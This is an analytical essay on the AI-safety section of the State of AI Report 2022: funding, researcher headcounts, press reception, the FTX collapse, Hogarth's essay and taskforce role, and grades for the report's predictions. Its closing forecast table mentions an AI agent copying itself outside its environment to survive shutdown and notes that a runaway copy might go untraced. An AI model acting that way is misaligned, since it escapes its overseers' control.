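
The State of AI Report 2022 counts all of Anthropic's funding as safety money, which is hard to defend on the report's own evidence. Anthropic trained large language models, and the 2021 edition counted only 42% of its staff as working on long-term alignment. Seven slides after the funding comparison, the 2022 report calls the London company Conjecture "the first well funded startup purely focusing on AGI alignment". If Conjecture was the first, Anthropic can't have been purely an alignment company. Conjecture had also raised millions, but it isn't in the footnote.

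Hogarth has a stake in Anthropic, but counting the company's money as safety funding doesn't help the slide's conclusion that safety funding is behind. Moving that money to the other side of the comparison would widen the gap.

These sums are also hard to compare with DeepMind's costs. Operating costs cover one year, whereas a startup may take several years to spend what it raises. DeepMind's costs include its own safety team, but the safety total leaves out what DeepMind and OpenAI spent on safety from their own budgets. Correcting for these differences probably wouldn't close the gap. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent worldwide on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, when companies were spending billions on capabilities.

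### Later counts of the field and the labs

By 2025 the field had grown to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in governance and policy, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page that relies on the 2025 field growth analysis. The 2022 version of the analysis gave about 300 and 100, respectively. (Two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent.)

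Part of the increase comes from better searching, because each update adds older groups that the previous one missed. The 2022 version put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 at under 50, and the 2025 version puts it at over 100 for the same year. Other mistakes inflate the count, such as two separate entries for the organisation Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40.

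The larger gap is probably among safety researchers at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, especially universities. 80,000 Hours now puts the number of people working on major AI risks at several thousand, according to *Safety Research & Resources*.

The 2025 analysis lists 85 technical safety researchers at the three large labs, compared with 55 in 2022. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. OpenAI's number is lower than in 2022, which is consistent with former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's account in Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly depleted the company's AGI safety researchers. Sutskever, whose work on safety had been an encouraging sign in the 2022 deck, left in May 2024. So did Jan Leike, who had led the company's "superalignment" team with him.

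The figures from 2026 are far higher, probably mostly because they use a broader definition. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company. He included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The 2025 analysis counted only 25 people at OpenAI, including ten in governance.

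In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote for Bloomberg that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. xAI reportedly had two or three of these staff and OpenAI about 200, which would leave around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

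Mentat also points out that the count doesn't define a safety role, so it may include people who moderate content or work on policy as well as alignment researchers. With a definition that broad, the launch text's figure of 300 safety researchers at large AI labs would have been about right in March 2026, more than three years after Benaich and Hogarth published it.

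## How the safety section was received and what became of its claims

The launch text's mistaken claim that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs did not spread far. Fortune, Bloomberg, The Batch and the translation-industry site Slator all wrote about the report. Only Bloomberg's columnist gave a headcount, and she didn't say the 300 worked at the labs. The others wrote mostly about other subjects, such as open-source models and Nvidia's hold on the chip market.

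### Press and podcasts

Olson (2022), in *Our Future Artificial Intelligence Overlords Need a Resistance Movement*, was the only journalist to make safety the whole story. She wrote that roughly 100 full-time researchers at the major labs had worked on safe systems in 2021, and that the new report found "still only about 300" working full-time on AI safety. The second figure matches the slide, but it directly follows a figure for the labs, so readers would probably have made the same false comparison as in the launch text.

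Olson also presented the figure of 300 as evidence of neglect, whereas Benaich and Hogarth had presented it at launch as a promising sign that safety was becoming a mainstream discipline. Hogarth agreed with her, calling it "a very low number". He also described the field as "kind of a Wild West", because open-source groups were releasing their own versions of tools that OpenAI kept under restricted access. He thought this was almost "the worst of both worlds", since anyone could misuse the open models and nobody oversaw what companies built in private.

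Olson's column grew out of a conversation with Hogarth and Benaich, so it is weak evidence that independent readers found the section important. Hogarth made his remarks in a live audio discussion with her on Twitter, and Benaich told readers of his newsletter, Air Street Press (2022), that he and Hogarth had discussed the importance of AI safety with her. The column did get wider circulation, though, when the Taipei Times (2022) reprinted it on 7 November.

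Kahn (2022) interviewed both authors for *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models*, an article in Fortune. He began with the spread of large models beyond the big companies, moved on to Nvidia, and covered safety in one paragraph near the end. Kahn wrote that Hogarth was "keen to talk about" safety and saw "a moral hazard" in how much money went into more powerful models and how few people worked on safety. In economics, moral hazard means that someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the cost. Kahn didn't give the figure of 300.

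The Batch, in *AI's Year in Review*, listed safety as one of four main findings but described it more broadly than the report did, including harmful output and undesirable social impact alongside uncontrolled AGI. That fairly describes the research on the slides, some of which dealt with rude or unhelpful chatbots, but the report's definition is limited to catastrophes. Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights* mentioned the new section in its closing lines. Both outlets cited the survey in which 69% of researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority.

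Podcasts covered the safety section at slightly greater length. In *The state of AI in 2022*, Anadiotis (2022) put "Safety" in the title of a half-hour interview with both authors. He released it the day after the report and wrote an accompanying article for VentureBeat. He also credited the two authors with "remarkable success" at predictions, although they had just marked half of their 2021 predictions wrong. About seven minutes of The Gradient's 79-minute episode *Nathan Benaich* (2022) covered safety and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. One topic was whether safety research also makes AI more capable.

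Safety researchers seem to have made little use of the slides. They had little reason to, because the headline number came from 80,000 Hours, an organisation many of them already knew.

### Objections to the definition and to the authors' investments

There is also little published criticism of the section itself. The main objection to its definition of safety came a year later and was aimed at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic group blog, listed harms that AI had already done, including errors that deprived people of state benefits and mistranslations that led to refugees being denied asylum. It criticised the summit's idea of safety for ignoring these harms in favour of dangers "hundreds of years from now".

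The complaint about present harm applies equally to Benaich and Hogarth's definition, but the complaint about timing doesn't, because the forecast in their 2021 edition had a median date of 2052 for transformative AI.

Hogarth answered a similar objection in his April 2023 essay for the Financial Times. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru had attacked the letter. The institute described existentially dangerous AI as "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In the text reposted by Today in the Markets, Hogarth replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive" and that an industry spending billions could afford to tackle both.

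That is a good answer about budgets, but it doesn't explain why a section called "AI Safety" should cover only one kind of harm. Hogarth's example of alignment work was training GPT-4 to refuse questions about how to self-harm, which is a danger to people now. The best defence of the narrow definition is that, without it, a count of safety researchers soon includes content moderators and policy staff, as the counts from 2026 probably did.

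Olson never adopted the narrow definition. She ended her 2022 column by discussing social media feeds that promote outrage, and suggested that changing the incentives behind them would be a good start for "AI alignment". When she returned to safety headcounts in March 2026, her reasons for concern included the technology's errors and its effects on mental health.

Reviewers showed little concern that investors were assessing a field they fund. The Batch wrote that the authors' perspective "may not be omniscient" but that it helps to know what funders are betting on. Kahn told his readers that Hogarth had invested in Anthropic. Olson named Anthropic as one of the startups trying to make AI safe but didn't mention Hogarth's stake, which her readers would have needed to know to judge his comments.

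The report could benefit companies its authors owned shares in. In *Your guide to AI* (2022), Air Street Press was pleased to report that the hosts of a popular business podcast had discussed Adept, one of the firm's investments, after finding it on slide 57 of the report.

In the essay, Hogarth disclosed that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic and said he had "grappled with these questions". He wrote that the company had invested substantially in alignment but was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI, and said he would stop investing in companies that contributed to the race. He also wanted governments to regulate the leading labs heavily and turn them into something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. This plan would be unlikely to enrich Anthropic's shareholders because it would remove the company's profit motive, even though strict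 rules can protect established companies from new rivals.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the AI safety donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. On 4 December, Air Street Press cited a Bloomberg report on a leaked balance sheet. According to the report, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into 70 AI-related companies, labs and individuals, including $500 million into Anthropic.

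Olson put Anthropic's fundraising that year at $580 million. If that total included all the FTX money, FTX accounted for about 86% of it. Benaich and Hogarth had counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety money, so a large part of the growth they reported depended on one investor who was about to go bankrupt.

The other recipients shared only about $30 million, an average of around $430,000 each. Many organisations feared being associated with fraud, and some were considering not using the money. In their newsletter, Benaich and Sebbouh thought it unclear how the safety field would develop and whether the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, would keep its influence in AI.

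Anthropic recovered quickly and announced a far larger investment within a year. Smaller groups had lost one of the field's two largest donors and became more dependent on the other, Dustin Moskovitz. The field kept growing, though the collapse may have slowed it.

### Hogarth's essay and his government post

Hogarth's essay is the clearest continuation of the safety section, but it doesn't use the section's main number, an estimate of 300 alignment researchers published under his name six months earlier. He instead cited the 2021 count of fewer than 100 and called the total "vanishingly small". The older figure was more alarming and better suited to an argument about the labs, but by then it was 18 months out of date.

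He went much further than the slides had. He called progress on alignment "mostly cosmetic", writing that companies could sometimes hide some of a model's bad behaviour from the public, but determined testers kept finding ways to bring it out. He proposed regulating attempts to build AGI as strictly as gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and putting narrower AI systems through something like the trials for new drugs.

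In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts could work on AGI only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to develop AGI would be illegal, and nothing could leave the facility for commercial use until somebody had proved it safe. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *FT*, credited the essay with getting "a lot of things right".

Hogarth also wrote that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. The British government set up an AI safety taskforce without waiting for one. Hogarth was leading the taskforce by October 2023, TIME (2023) reported in its article on that year's edition, which Benaich had compiled without him.

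The report contributed to the essay. Hogarth used its data, and he wrote that the concerns his work had raised over several years turned into "deep fear" at a dinner in February 2023. No comparable evidence links the report to the taskforce. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter all came between the safety section and his appointment, and each reached far more people than the section's twelve slides near the end of the report. The British government had already written about the long-term risk from AGI in 2021, before the section appeared. Co-writing a well-known report may have helped Hogarth get the job, but so may his essay, his investments and his contacts in the industry.

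### Grading the two safety predictions

Two of the nine predictions in the 2022 edition came from the safety section, and Benaich graded them in October 2023. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the grades and the reasons for them.

The 2022 report predicted that more than $100 million would be "invested in dedicated AI Alignment organisations in the next year" as more people became aware of the risk of letting capabilities run ahead of safety. Benaich marked the prediction a hit, citing only Anthropic's raise of up to $4 billion in September 2023.

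Anthropic doesn't fit the prediction's wording, since by the report's 2021 count most of the company's staff weren't working on alignment. Six months before the report graded the prediction, Hogarth, who helped write it, described Anthropic as doing similar research to DeepMind and OpenAI.

The stated motive is also doubtful. The grade includes no evidence that investors backed Anthropic because they worried about safety, and Hogarth had written in April that he found it hard to persuade other investors to fund alignment.

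The prediction was about organisations, not projects, and the evidence supports a grade of partial at most. A more generous reading would count Anthropic's spending on alignment. Anthropic would have needed to spend only 2.5% of $4 billion on alignment to pass $100 million, and it very likely planned to spend more. Without Anthropic, $100 million would have been hard to reach, since it was about twice what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole world spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020.

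The other prediction was that an elected politician in Britain, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs, which follow stricter rules the more dangerous the germs they handle. Kahn had picked this as one of the report's most intriguing forecasts. Benaich marked it a miss because, although calls for regulation had grown louder, nobody in office had backed this approach.

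The grade of "miss" is probably right, though hard to confirm. A statement by one member of any of these parliaments would have made the prediction correct, and Benaich could hardly have checked what every member had said. The grade is still more trustworthy than the one for Anthropic, because overlooking someone would have hurt the report's own score.

### Safety in the editions from 2023 to 2026

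Safety kept its place after Hogarth left. Benaich's 2023 deck and his 2024 deck both have a safety section between politics and the predictions, as in 2022. The predictions themselves paid less attention to it. The website now labels each forecast by subject, and none from 2023 or 2024 has the label "Safety":

| Edition | Forecasts labelled "Safety" | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A major research institution stops publishing key work openly for geopolitical reasons | Hit |
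| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Miss |
| 2022 | Dedicated alignment organisations receive over $100 million | Hit |
| 2025 | A cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial |
| 2026 | Attackers relying mainly on AI steal all the weights of a top lab's closed frontier model | Open |
| 2026 | An agent in use copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after the original is shut down | Open |
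| 2026 | US labs launch products that help others defend against cyber threats from frontier AI | Open |

The labels slightly understate how much the forecasts cover safety. The "Policy" label includes the biosafety forecast and a 2023 forecast that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. Benaich graded the governance forecast correct because the commitments from the British summit and its successor in Seoul were voluntary. Still, only four of the 69 graded forecasts have the safety label, compared with three of the nine open ones.

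The 2025 grade looks lenient. The State of AI Report graded the forecast "partial" because AI risks came up at the UN Security Council in September 2026. But the forecast was for an attack that would force an emergency debate, and the grader found no such debate.

The forecasts have also changed in subject since the State of AI Report 2022, which made predictions about money for alignment and rules for labs. Two of the 2026 forecasts are about harm that AI systems might cause, by stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by surviving a shutdown. Either event could happen without the public finding out, since a lab might keep a theft secret and people might fail to trace a runaway copy. A "miss" in October 2027 would therefore mean only that nobody had reported such an event. The forecast about defensive products is much easier to check and to fulfil because it depends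 only on what the labs decide to sell.
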